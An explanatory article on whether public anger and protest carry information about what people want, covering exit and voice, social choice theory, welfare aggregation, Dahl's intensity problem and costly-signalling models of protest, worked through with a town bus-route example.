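# Public anger and protest as evidence of what people want, and how optimizing systems lose it

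## What does it mean to treat anger as evidence?

Public anger is anger that people direct at governments, companies and other bodies with power over them. People express it in letters, posts and speeches, and some go on to march, strike or occupy buildings. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether officials should learn anything from it. On one view, an angry public is reporting harms and wrongs that elections, surveys and statistics fail to record. On the other, anger clouds judgement and organised groups can stir it up at will, so a sound procedure should set it aside and decide on the merits. The dispute matters more in practice as governments hand more decisions to formulas and software, including software that sorts and summarises what members of the public write to them.

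Treating anger as evidence means letting it change one's beliefs about what people want, how much they want it, or how others have treated them. It doesn't require giving in to the anger. A doctor may examine a patient's knee because the patient shouted, but still choose the treatment on other grounds.

### The basic terms

Suppose a city council plans to replace a slow bus route through an old neighbourhood with a faster one along the main road. A preference is a ranking of options, so a student who would rather have the fast route has a preference. Preference intensity is how much a person cares which option the council picks. A woman who rides the old route to dialysis three times a week cares far more than the student, who would save two minutes, but each would get one vote in a ballot.

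A grievance is a complaint about being treated wrongly, which is more than a wish for a different outcome. Residents have a grievance if they learn that the council signed the contract for the new buses before inviting their comments, and even a resident who likes the new route can share it. In their research review *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) distinguish complaints about unfair outcomes from complaints about unfair procedures and disrespectful treatment, and report that people care more about how authorities treat them than about the outcome.

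Legitimacy is people's acceptance that an authority has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. A rider who grumbles about losing her route but still thinks the decision was the council's to make regards the council as legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who explained stable rule by the ruled people's belief in it. Many philosophers instead use the word for authority that is rightful or justified, whatever anyone believes. A march can show that the marchers refuse to accept an authority, but it does not prove that the authority lacks the right to rule.

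A welfare metric is a number that analysts use to sum up how well a population is doing or how much it would gain from a policy, such as GDP, net benefit in money or average life satisfaction. The council's planners use a crude one when they add up the minutes that all riders would save. An optimizing system is a procedure that picks whatever scores best on a stated measure. It can be automated, like a timetable program that selects the network with the most minutes saved, or bureaucratic, like a planning office whose rules require staff to do the same calculation by hand.

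If 9,000 riders would each save two minutes a day and 100 riders would each lose an hour, the gain is 18,000 minutes and the loss is 6,000, so the system picks the new route. It counts the dialysis patient's lost hour at the same rate per minute as everyone else's time, but it leaves out the complaint about the contract because nobody can express it in minutes.

### Feeling, expression and protest

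In everyday speech, "anger" covers an emotion, what people say and write when they feel it, and what crowds do about it. These give an observer quite different kinds of evidence.

Researchers can measure anger even when people don't express it publicly. The polling company Gallup found that 22% of adults worldwide in 2024 had felt anger "during a lot of the day" before the survey, a higher share than a decade earlier. Chad heads Gallup's ranking on that question. A minister there could gather from this that many citizens are having bad days, but not whether the cause was the government, the heat or a family dispute.

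People who express anger usually show what they are angry at. Van Kleef, in *The emerging view of emotion as social information*, proposes that emotional displays clear up ambiguous situations by informing other people about the expresser's feelings, goals, motives and intentions. Van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, tested part of this idea with short invented stories. In one experiment, 179 Americans read about a friend describing a recent car accident. The friend was angry in one version and regretful in another, while a control version mentioned no emotion. Participants rated how responsible another person was for what had happened, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 for the angry friend, 3.90 for the control version and 3.39 for the regretful friend. In a further experiment, about a job interview, participants also took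 anger as a sign of injustice.

No version of the accident story contained any facts about who caused the crash. The participants learned how the friend saw the matter and moved some way towards that view. So anger can show people what the angry person's judgement is, and it can also persuade them of something that may be false. The effect may well be weaker outside the laboratory, since an official reading a stranger's letter has less reason for sympathy than someone picturing a good friend. Also, anyone can type a furious post in a minute, whether or not they are angry, while people who fear the consequences keep quiet.

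Protest is collective action in which participants give up time or money, or risk their safety. Some scholars define it more broadly. *Individuals in Action* (2024), a later book by the two psychologists who reviewed the field in 2013, counts any expression of objection by people acting as part of a group, including signing an online petition or deliberately buying a fairtrade chocolate bar. The narrower definition is more useful here because the sacrifice helps show how much people care. The book describes two Dutch campaigns against cruise missiles, one built on a street demonstration and the other on a petition. Sympathy for the cause was about equal in both. Most of the people who meant to sign did so, but more than half of those who meant to demonstrate stayed away. Theorists call an act like turning out to demonstrate a costly signal, which is believable because someone who cared little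 would not make the sacrifice.

The difficulty of protesting also keeps aggrieved people at home. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write that "Grievances abound while protest does not." They describe four steps before someone joins a protest: a person has to sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, want to go and be able to go. People drop out at each step. They are more likely to protest if they belong to a network where others talk politics, and if they believe protest will work. In *Individuals in Action*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans add that the most common response to a grievance is to do nothing. A large protest is therefore some evidence of strong feeling, but the absence of protest is poor evidence of contentment. Most findings in this literature are correlations, as its reviewers point out, so they are better evidence of who protests than of why.

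### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of complaint as information in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how the managers of a declining organisation find out that something is wrong. Dissatisfied people can leave, as when a customer switches brands or a member resigns, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaining, petitioning or protesting, which he called voice.

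Exit reaches management as a fall in sales or membership. It is hard to ignore and requires no conversation, but managers have to guess whether the price, the product or a rival drove people away. Voice is messier and takes more effort from the customer, but it can include the reason.

Hirschman also argued, more surprisingly, that easy exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality tend to notice a decline early and would complain the most about it. If a good alternative exists, they are also among the first to leave, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway performed badly for years while trucks competed for its freight. The shippers with the most to complain about switched to trucks. Their departure did not force a reform because the railway could cover the lost revenue with public money, and the people who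 might have campaigned for reform no longer had a reason to. Loyalty, the last word of the title, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work.

Economists have since tested parts of Hirschman's theory. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where customers have few other firms to turn to, and applies it to tweets addressed to the major US airlines. Customers tweeted at the airlines more when the quality of service fell. This result is modest, but it is evidence against the suspicion that people complain at a constant rate whatever happens.

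Governments are especially hard to leave. A resident who dislikes the council's buses can buy a car, if she has the money, but she cannot switch councils without moving house, and leaving a country is much harder. Officials therefore learn little from departures and have to rely on voice. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report that anger goes mostly with lawful protest by people who think they can succeed, while contempt goes with violence by people who see legitimate channels as closed. This suggests that an angry crowd still expects something from the authority it is protesting against. Hirschman thought there could be too much voice, because managers need time to respond to complaints, and harassment can get in the way of the repairs it demands.

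### Two opposed claims

In *The Uses of Anger*, a well-known keynote to the National Women's Studies Association in June 1981, the poet and essayist Audre Lorde said that anger is "loaded with information and energy" (Lorde, 1981). She said that her fear of her own anger had taught her nothing, and that her listeners' fear of it would teach them nothing either. The information concerned racism, including racism among people who thought of themselves as allies, who are unlikely to report it in a questionnaire. Philosophers make a related point when they call anger apt, meaning that it correctly responds to a real wrong, whether or not it does any good.

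The opposing claim is that anger is noise, pressure or manipulation, and that a good decision process should filter it out. Madison gave the American version in *Federalist 49* (1788), where he argued that only the public's reason should control the government, and that the government should control the public's passions. But he was arguing specifically against calling popular conventions to settle disputes between branches of government, because most of their members would be past, present or would-be members of the branch whose conduct was in question. His objection to letting angry people decide these disputes leaves open whether a calmer decision-maker should treat their anger as evidence.

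US agencies also filter what the public tells them. When an agency proposes a rule, it invites the public to comment, and officials must consider the comments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's tips for commenters explain that the process "is not a vote", and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. This is sensible because a campaign group can write one letter and have ten thousand supporters send it, so the number that arrive depends mainly on the length of the group's mailing list. If agencies gave way to volume, they would also encourage people to produce more of it. The groups best at organising outrage would benefit, and people with an equally serious complaint but no organiser would lose.

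The NRC tips allow for personal experience, listing a rule's effect on the commenter among the things that can justify a comment. The disagreement is over what else a mass of letters might contain. *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that individual comments are typically far more than yes or no votes, because the writers give detailed reasons. Borrowed wording should not count against these commenters, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. The essay acknowledges that not every submission is useful, citing a credit card statement that someone accidentally uploaded to a consultation on health insurance.

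Distinguishing pressure from information resolves part of the disagreement. Pressure affects an official's interests, for example by keeping a road blocked or her seat at risk until she yields, while information affects her beliefs. A blockade can do both, and an official may reasonably resist the pressure while considering the information. People can still disagree about whether a protest offers any information, and the answer will vary from case to case.

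### Three tests

Cases of public anger differ in whether the anger carries information, whether other sources lack that information, and whether the information is accurate enough to act on.

Anger carries information if it is more likely to appear when something is wrong than when nothing is. Probability theory makes this exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the new bus route does serious harm which the planners have missed, and let E be the arrival of two hundred furious letters. Bayes' rule gives

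odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of the letters if the harm is real. Suppose the council starts with a 20% belief in the harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that such a flood of letters arrives in 60% of cases of serious harm and in 30% of harmless ones. The ratio is 2, the odds rise to 1 to 2, and the belief rises to one in three. Now suppose that a local group can produce two hundred letters against any change whatever. The ratio is 1, and the council should believe exactly what it believed before. The charge that anger is noise comes down to saying that this ratio is close to 1. It is a factual charge, and officials can check it against past cases.

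Real information adds nothing if officials already have it. If the council has surveyed the riders and knows that a hundred of them lose an hour a day, it learns nothing new from letters about the lost hour. It may learn something from letters about the contract, because a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask. Whether letters add information has to be judged against the sources officials have in time for the decision, not against a survey that somebody could have run but didn't.

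How accurate the information must be depends on what officials mean to do with it. A one-in-three chance of serious harm is ample reason to send someone to ride the old route for an afternoon, but probably not enough to cancel a signed contract. Angry people can also be right about some things and wrong about others. The letter writers may be correct about the harm but blame the council for a cut that a national ministry imposed, and experiments by van Doorn and colleagues suggest that readers will tend to believe both claims. The number of letters is also hard to interpret. Two hundred writers may be everyone who minds, or several thousand people may mind, of whom only two hundred had heard of the plan and had a free evening to write.

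A low-turnout election, a survey with a poor response rate and a total of minutes saved are also evidence about what people want, and like anger, each can be uninformative, redundant or wrong.

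## What do votes and welfare totals leave out?

An election result or a total of minutes saved reduces many people's situations to a few numbers, which leaves out some facts about those people. The economist Amartya Sen turned this observation into a way of studying decision procedures. In *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, Sen (2011) argues that any procedure for making a collective choice uses some kinds of information, called its informational basis, and ignores others. Majority rule, for instance, uses people's votes but does not directly take into account whether the voters are rich or poor, or how much they care. If two situations differ only in something that a procedure ignores, it must give the same result in both. Anyone who knows the informational basis can therefore work out beforehand which complaints cannot change the outcome.

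### One bus route, two answers

In a smaller version of the bus dispute, a town of a hundred residents has to decide whether to close a route. Closing it would lower sixty residents' taxes a little, and each of them would gain 1 unit of welfare. The other forty ride the bus, and each would lose 2 units. The forty are also poor, and each could pay at most $1 to keep the route. Each of the sixty would pay $1 to close it.

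| Procedure | What it counts | For closing | For keeping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | heads | 60 | 40 | close |
| Welfare sum | units of welfare | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | keep |
| Willingness to pay | dollars | 60 × $1 = $60 | 40 × $1 = $40 | close |

The residents and their stakes are the same in every row. The vote and the dollar total both lead to closure, the vote because it counts each rider once however much she stands to lose, and the dollar total because it counts her loss only up to what she can afford. If the forty were richer and could pay $2 each, the dollar total would be $80 for keeping the route and $60 for closing it, while the vote would still be 60 to 40 for closing it.

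### What a ranking can show

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds in the right direction when a voter changes her mind. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, regards this as the reason majority rule is so compelling for two options. But May compared rules whose only input is which option each voter prefers. The welfare sum also treats residents alike, since if one of the sixty swapped stakes with one of the forty, the totals would still be 60 and 80. So equal treatment doesn't by itself require ignoring intensity.

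In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn each person's ranking of the options into a single ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions. The procedure must handle any combination of individual rankings, always produce a consistent social ranking, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. It must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions when there are more than two options. Majority rule, for example, can produce an inconsistent ranking. If three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

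A good argument for independence is that a sensible rule that satisfies it would prevent vote splitting. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich.

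The same condition also rules out the usual way of inferring intensity from rankings. Maskin shows this with an example that also works for the bus route. Suppose there is a third option, a shared taxi that riders must book a day ahead. The sixty rank closing first, keeping second and the taxi third. The forty rank keeping first, the taxi second and closing last. They prefer even an inconvenient taxi to closure, so they probably mind closure a good deal. The Borda count reflects this by giving 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Keeping the route gets 240 points and closing it gets 220. Now suppose the forty rank the taxi below closure. Keeping still gets 240, but closing rises to 260 and wins. Nobody has changed their mind about closing versus keeping, so any rule that satisfies independence must rank those two the same way in both cases.

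The inference about intensity is sound if an observer has no reason beforehand to expect any particular option to be worth more than the others. Suppose someone's three options are worth 10, 6 and 1 to her. Neighbours in her ranking differ by 4 or 5, and the top and bottom differ by 9. Whatever the three numbers are, the top and bottom differ by more than neighbours do. Maskin therefore proposes relaxing independence so that the result can also depend on how many options each person places between two others. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this relaxed condition and several undemanding ones.

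The gap is between one person's own options, so it doesn't show whether the forty care more than the sixty. Voters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretend to prefer the taxi to keeping the route, keeping falls to 180 points and closing wins with 220. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

Late in life Arrow acknowledged that voters could give grades such as "good" and "bad", which contain more information than a ranking. But a procedure can collect that extra information and not use it. Suppose the town gives each option its median grade, the one in the middle when all hundred are lined up from best to worst. The sixty grade closing the route "good" and keeping it "acceptable", while the forty grade closing it "terrible" and keeping it "good". The median is "good" for closing and "acceptable" for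 keeping, so the route closes. The medians would have been the same if the forty had graded closing it merely "poor".

### Adding up welfare

The economist John Harsanyi defended the utilitarian rule of choosing whatever makes the sum of everyone's utility largest. Economists use "utility" to mean a number for how well off a person is in a given situation, or how much she prefers one situation to another. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Voters and officials face the same kind of question when they decide whom to help.

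To do this they have to compare gains and losses between people, judging, for instance, that a rider's loss is twice a taxpayer's gain. They don't need to know who was better off to begin with. The utility version of John Rawls's theory of justice judges a society by how its worst-off members fare, so it requires knowing who is worst off but not how the sizes of gains and losses compare. If the forty are the worst-off people in town, a follower of Rawls keeps the route even if closing it would bring the sixty 10 units each. A utilitarian would close it in that case, because the total gain of 600 units exceeds the total loss of 80.

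Utilitarians are indifferent to how total welfare is spread among people. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of someone who gets less enjoyment from each unit of income, perhaps because of a disability. A planner maximising the total would give that person less money than everyone else.

How strongly people want something can also differ from how much it affects their welfare. A resident who never takes the bus may care fiercely about the route for her neighbours' sake, though closing it would hardly affect her. Whether her feeling belongs in the total depends on whether the planners mean to add up welfare or strength of preference.

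### Putting it in money

In cost-benefit analysis, officials measure a benefit by the most people would pay for it, and a loss by what they would pay to avoid it. Money is a common unit, and analysts can estimate the amounts from what people buy or how far they travel. But a rich person's mild wish can outweigh a poor person's serious need.

One correction is income weighting. McKenney explains it in *Updating Circular A-4* by the principle that an additional dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one. In the bus case, a dollar is worth 2 units of welfare to each of the forty and 1 unit to each of the sixty. Counting the forty's dollars double gives 80 for keeping the route and 60 for closing it, the same totals as the welfare sum.

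The US government briefly allowed such weights in Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the November 2023 revision introduced the option of weights based on how much welfare people at different incomes get from one more dollar. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

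Critics of weighting say that a single weighted figure mixes up two questions, whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs and who receives them. They often add that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor. That is a fair point if somebody makes the transfer, but otherwise the forty lose their bus and get nothing. The choice of weight is also open to dispute, and it decides the bus case, where the route stays open if the weight is above 1.5 and closes if it is below. Unweighted dollars don't avoid this problem, because using them to judge overall welfare assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everybody.

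### Can anyone compare two people's feelings?

Both the welfare sum and the income weight depend on a claim that one person's loss is bigger than another's gain. Lionel Robbins, the economist who did most to discredit such claims, wrote in 1938 that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". He accepted that people make these comparisons, but he thought they were closer to value judgements than to verifiable facts. Arrow took a similar view, so he admitted only rankings. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person's intensities are measured on a private scale, and that it goes away only when the scales are comparable between people.

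From the 1940s, economists who refused to compare one person's welfare with another's relied on the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This criterion gives the town no guidance, because closing the route hurts forty people and reopening it would hurt sixty. Most policies hurt somebody, so an economist who uses only this criterion has little to say about them.

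Harsanyi answered Robbins by arguing that differences in people's tastes have causes, such as genes, upbringing and experience. In principle, psychological laws connect those causes to how much a person gets out of given circumstances. The laws are the same for everyone, so one function V(circumstances, personal characteristics) would give everyone's utility. Nobody knows this function well, and people make mistakes when they estimate it, particularly for those from very different backgrounds, but a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi saw real trouble in cases such as esoteric abstract art, whose admirers may be deceiving themselves about how much they enjoy it. He thought few public decisions depend on such cases, and a decision to cut the bus to a clinic certainly does not.

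Sen argues that rough comparisons are often enough. People can agree that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if they can't compare everyone's feelings exactly. In the town, sixty people gain from cutting the route and forty lose, so keeping it gives the higher welfare total if each rider loses more than 1.5 times what each taxpayer gains. A council confident that the true ratio is between 1.8 and 4 can decide on this basis, but one whose range runs from 1.2 to 4 can't.

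Deprivation can also change what people want, which is a harder problem. Sen describes destitute people and tyrannised citizens who learn to take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what seems possible. Riders who have had poor service for years may report that losing the bus would cost them little. The measured loss is then too small, and the error works against the people with the least. Sen prefers to look at what people are able to do, which here would mean asking whether the forty can still reach a doctor or a job. Anger can be distorted in the same way, because someone who has stopped hoping for a decent bus may not be furious when it goes.

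Asking people directly how strongly they want something is also difficult, because their answers are hard to check. Maskin notes that an official can test a claimed ranking by offering the person a choice, but has no similar test for a claimed intensity. Economists can infer something from the gambles a person will accept, but those choices also reflect her attitude to risk. And residents who know their numbers will decide the outcome have a reason to inflate them. If each of the sixty reports a gain of 5, they win by 300 to 80. Designers of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, and of life-satisfaction surveys have looked for ways around these problems.

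### Dahl's passionate minority

Political scientists call the clash between the first two rows of the table the intensity problem. Robert Dahl raised it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), asking what a democracy should do when a minority cares far more about an issue than the majority on the other side. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, notes that Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about the western lands. The quarrel was over whether slaveholders could take slavery into those lands, which should worry anyone who thinks passion deserves extra weight. Even a very strong preference can deserve no satisfaction at all, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that the urgency of a person's claim differs from the strength of her wish.

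In everyday life, most people give way to someone who feels strongly. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working and badly wants to sit and chat, so letting him have his way seems both fair and prudent. But his friends can see that he is tired, and he would lose their goodwill if he lied about how he felt. Voters are mostly strangers, so they mostly lack these checks. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail simply because they are intense. They also doubt that polls asking people how strongly they agree measure intensity in a form that a political system can use.

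Dahl thought that probably nobody would want majority rule in every situation, but he concluded that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules" (quoted in adambrown.info's reading notes, *Dahl Preface to Democratic Theory*). He found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate reliably protects intense minorities, though people often credit the US Constitution with doing so. The Senate doesn't because it gives small states extra weight on every issue, including those their residents don't care about.

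Other theorists have replied that counting everyone equally is a deliberate safeguard. Henry Mayo said in 1960 that a bare majority of lukewarm voters should overrule a passionate minority of almost the same size. Kendall and Carey complain that he gave no real justification, saying only that the case would hardly arise except with alienated or permanent minorities.

Dahl's later work gives a better reason for caution. In *On Political Equality*, quoted in Democracy Paradox's review *Robert Dahl* (2019), he wrote that "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." If passion earned extra weight, somebody would have to judge whose passion was real, and that person would hold a great deal of power. Dahl's earlier book adds a historical reason. According to Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), he observed that the minorities a political system protects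 are too often the rich and powerful. He also thought judicial review had mostly served the powerful up to his own time, with the best-known case being the Dred Scott ruling of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans.

These are good reasons to give each person one vote, but they don't justify ignoring how much people care. Sen considers voting entirely natural for elections, referendums and committees but unsuitable for judging how well a society is doing, partly because people who don't vote aren't counted and partly because votes can't be used to compare one person's gain with another's loss. A council elected by equal votes can still find out what closing a bus route would do to the riders before it decides. This matters most for the permanent minorities whom Mayo set aside. People who lose one vote may win the next, but if the same forty residents lose every time, their losses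 add up and equal voting does nothing to make up for them.

### When the intensities are right

Suppose the council has solved all of these problems and knows exactly what everyone gains and loses. Closing the route changes total welfare by 60 minus 80, which is −20, or −0.2 per resident. These figures would be the same if one rider lost 80 and the other 39 lost nothing. If the tax saving were instead worth 2 to each of the sixty residents who gain, the total would be +40 and the average +0.4, so the council would close the route, even though this would harm the forty riders just as much as before. Neither the total nor the average shows who those riders are or whether they also lost the last three times.

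Sen uses the word welfarism for the view that only people's utilities matter in judging how good a situation is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government takes a little money from Peter, who is very rich, and gives it to Paul, who is destitute. In a second case, Peter is the poor one and Paul is rich, but the government still takes from Peter and gives to Paul. Each man always prefers to have more, so their rankings are the same in both cases, and a welfarist who works only from rankings must judge the two transfers alike. Someone who adds up comparable utilities can tell them apart, because a poor man loses more utility than a rich man when the money is taken.

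Adding up utilities can still miss a grievance. Imagine two towns where closing a route produces the same gains and losses. One council published its figures, heard the riders out and then closed the route. The other had promised riders ten more years of service in return for their support on an earlier tax, but closed the route in the third year. The welfare totals are the same, but only the second town's riders have a grievance against their council.

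A welfare total can include the effects of a broken promise, but not the breach itself. A defender of the welfare sum will object that the numbers wouldn't really match, because broken promises upset people and make them less willing to trust the council next time. A careful analyst should count that distress and lost trust, but both depend on what the riders expected and knew. The breach would barely change the total if the riders had expected the council to cheat them, and it might not change the total at all if the council kept it secret.

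The town could count the promise separately. Even Arrow's independence condition allows this, since it restricts which preferences may count in comparing two options but doesn't exclude other facts, such as people's rights. But officials have to know about the promise first. If the councillors who made it have left and nobody wrote it down, the present council may hear of it only from the riders' angry letters.

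## How can a protest show how much people care?

A council can check a complaint about a broken promise against its old minutes, but it has no such record to check when a rider writes that the bus is her whole life. If the council gave more weight to replies that expressed stronger feelings, it would get desperate letters from both sides and have no better idea of who meant them.

Economists call a message like this cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be useful when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A rider who reports that a bus shelter floods has no reason to lie to a council that wants dry shelters. Cheap talk stops being useful when the speaker wants the listener to believe a claim whether or not it is true.

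A costly signal, such as giving up a Saturday to stand outside the town hall, can show how much people care if the sacrifice is the right size. Two bus riders may find the Saturday equally tiresome, but if one values the bus at half a Saturday and the other at ten Saturdays, only the second has enough to gain by protesting. The sacrifice must be greater than what someone who cares a little could gain by pretending to care a lot, but smaller than what someone who cares a lot gains by protesting.

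### Three residents and two candidates

Hill builds this idea into a small model of an election. Applied to the bus dispute, the model has three residents: two taxpayers who want to close the route and one rider who wants to keep it. Everyone knows who wants what. Getting her way is worth either 1 or a larger number B to each resident, and losing is worth 0. Each resident knows her own value, but the others know only that it is B with probability q. In Hill's example, B is 6 and q is 0.25.

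The residents first choose whether to do something that takes time, effort or money, such as marching or donating. Two candidates for the council see what the residents have done, and each promises either to close the route or to keep it. Then the residents vote.

The candidates have no opinion about buses and only want votes. A resident's vote depends partly on the route and partly on everything else, which the model represents by a random number. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, a resident with intensity 1 votes for a candidate who sides with her over a rival who doesn't with probability 0.55. For a resident with intensity 6, the probability is 0.8. A candidate who sides with an intense rider against two mild taxpayers therefore expects 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.7 of the three votes. If one of the taxpayers is also intense, the candidate expects only 0.8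 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.45, less than half of the three votes. In general, both candidates promise to keep the route if they believe the rider's intensity is at least the sum of the two taxpayers' intensities.

If nobody can signal, the candidates have to go by averages. Each resident's expected intensity is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25, so the two taxpayers outweigh the rider by 4.5 to 2.25 and the route closes. The rider can't change this by saying she cares intensely, because if the candidates believed her, a mild rider would say the same thing.

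Now suppose the candidates take a costly act as proof of intensity. The rider's act saves the route only if neither taxpayer acts, and with intense taxpayers acting and mild ones staying home, the probability of that is (1 − q)² = 0.5625. For a mild rider this chance is worth 0.5625 × 1, so an act that costs 0.5625 wipes out what she could gain by pretending. A taxpayer who stays home still gets the closure unless the rider acts and the other taxpayer does not, so her chance of winning is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125. The four kinds of resident face these expected payoffs:

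| Resident | If she acts | If she stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rider | 0.5625 × 1 − 0.5625 = 0 | 0 |
| Intense rider | 0.5625 × 6 − 0.5625 = 2.81 | 0 |
| Mild taxpayer | 1 − 0.5625 = 0.44 | 0.8125 × 1 = 0.81 |
| Intense taxpayer | 6 − 0.5625 = 5.44 | 0.8125 × 6 = 4.88 |

Intense residents on both sides do better by acting. A mild taxpayer does better by staying home. A mild rider gains nothing by acting, so by assumption she stays home too. The candidates can therefore tell from who acted how strongly each resident feels. They keep the route only when the rider acts and neither taxpayer does, which happens about 14% of the time.

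An act with a higher cost would also work, up to 1.125, where an intense taxpayer would start to prefer staying home. Hill settles on 0.5625 because no mild resident could gain from an act with a higher cost, so the candidates have no reason to require one. A town that makes demonstrations more troublesome than this adds to the demonstrators' burden without giving the candidates any more information.

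The same model has other equilibria, meaning other combinations of behaviour and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In one, only the rider ever acts, at a cost of at least 1, and the taxpayers stay home however much they care. In another, which exists only if intense feeling is common, one taxpayer acts when she feels intensely and the other never acts. The candidates know which taxpayers never act, so they don't take those taxpayers' absence as a sign of mild feeling. A real official who sees no counter-demonstration would have to know which equilibrium she is in to judge whether the absence shows mild feeling.

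### Is the information worth the price?

Before any resident knows her own intensity, the town should expect total welfare of 4.5 without protest and about 4.64 with it. Without protest, the route always closes and the two taxpayers expect 2.25 each. Protest changes the decision only when an intense rider faces two mild taxpayers, which has a probability of 0.1406. The total is then 6 instead of 2, so the expected gain is 0.1406 × 4 = 0.5625. Each of the three residents also has a 0.25 chance of being intense and losing 0.5625 by protesting to prove it, which makes a total expected loss of about 0.42.

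The town is slightly better off overall, but finding out who cares uses up three-quarters of the gain. The rider's expected welfare rises from 0 to 0.70, while the taxpayers' combined welfare falls from 4.5 to 3.94, because they sometimes lose the decision and sometimes have to take costly action to defend it. Hill points out that a majority would vote to abolish costly political action if it could.

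For any B, and any q below one half, the expected gain is q(1 − q)²(B − 2) and the expected cost is 3q(1 − q)². The gain is larger only if B is above 5. If B is 4 and q is still 0.25, the residents behave exactly as before and the candidates still learn everyone's intensity, but expected welfare drops from 3.5 to about 3.36. A protest can thus be perfectly informative and still not be worth its cost. When q is above one half the requirement is stricter, and at q = 0.6 intense residents must care more than 6.5 times as much as mild ones. (Hill's paper also compares 12.8 with 12 for the original example. Those figures start from residents who already know they are intense, so they don't measure the same thing as 4.64 and 4.5.)

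Hill considers a scheme in which residents pay money instead of wasting Saturdays. They report their intensities, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs the others. Nobody gains by lying, and the route stays open exactly when the rider's stake exceeds the taxpayers' combined stake. But the expected payments are 0.75, and Hill's formula subtracts them, leaving a total of about 4.31, which is worse than having no signal at all. This seems too hard on the scheme, because the council could spend the payments on something useful, whereas lost Saturdays can't be recovered.

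In the model, people can show how much they care by accepting embarrassment as well as by spending time or money. Hill suggests that this is why some voters publicly back a candidate with a history of corruption, or give survey answers that make them look foolish. An analyst would probably attribute such answers to ignorance. Hill doesn't test this suggestion, and ignorance must explain plenty of foolish survey answers.

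The model's weakest part is its size, because with only three residents every act makes a visible difference. In a town of thousands, a rider may reason that the crowd will look the same without her and leave the marching to others. Hill avoids this problem by assuming that candidates treat a group as intense only if every member acts, so each person's absence matters. Real officials don't count crowds that way. The example shows how the burden of protesting can sort people by how much they care, but not how well it would do so in a real town.

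### When the official is unsure of the facts

In other models of protest, the official lacks a different kind of information. The council may know roughly what everyone wants but not whether the new route will leave patients stranded. Each resident has a little evidence, perhaps from trying the walk to the new stop or talking to a neighbour who did. A protest is then informative if people who have seen signs of harm are more likely to turn up than people who haven't.

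In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) asked whose decision to protest depends on their evidence about a policy. Some extremists protest whatever they have seen, to push the leader towards their side. Others have evidence that would hurt their side, so they stay home and hope the leader decides without it. Many moderates care too little about the outcome to protest. That leaves the activist moderates, who care enough to act and whose opinion depends on what they know. A sensible leader estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes policy only if the remaining number passes a threshold. If 150 people in town turn out against any change to the buses, a crowd of 160 is little evidence that a particular change is bad, but a crowd of 400 is much stronger evidence.

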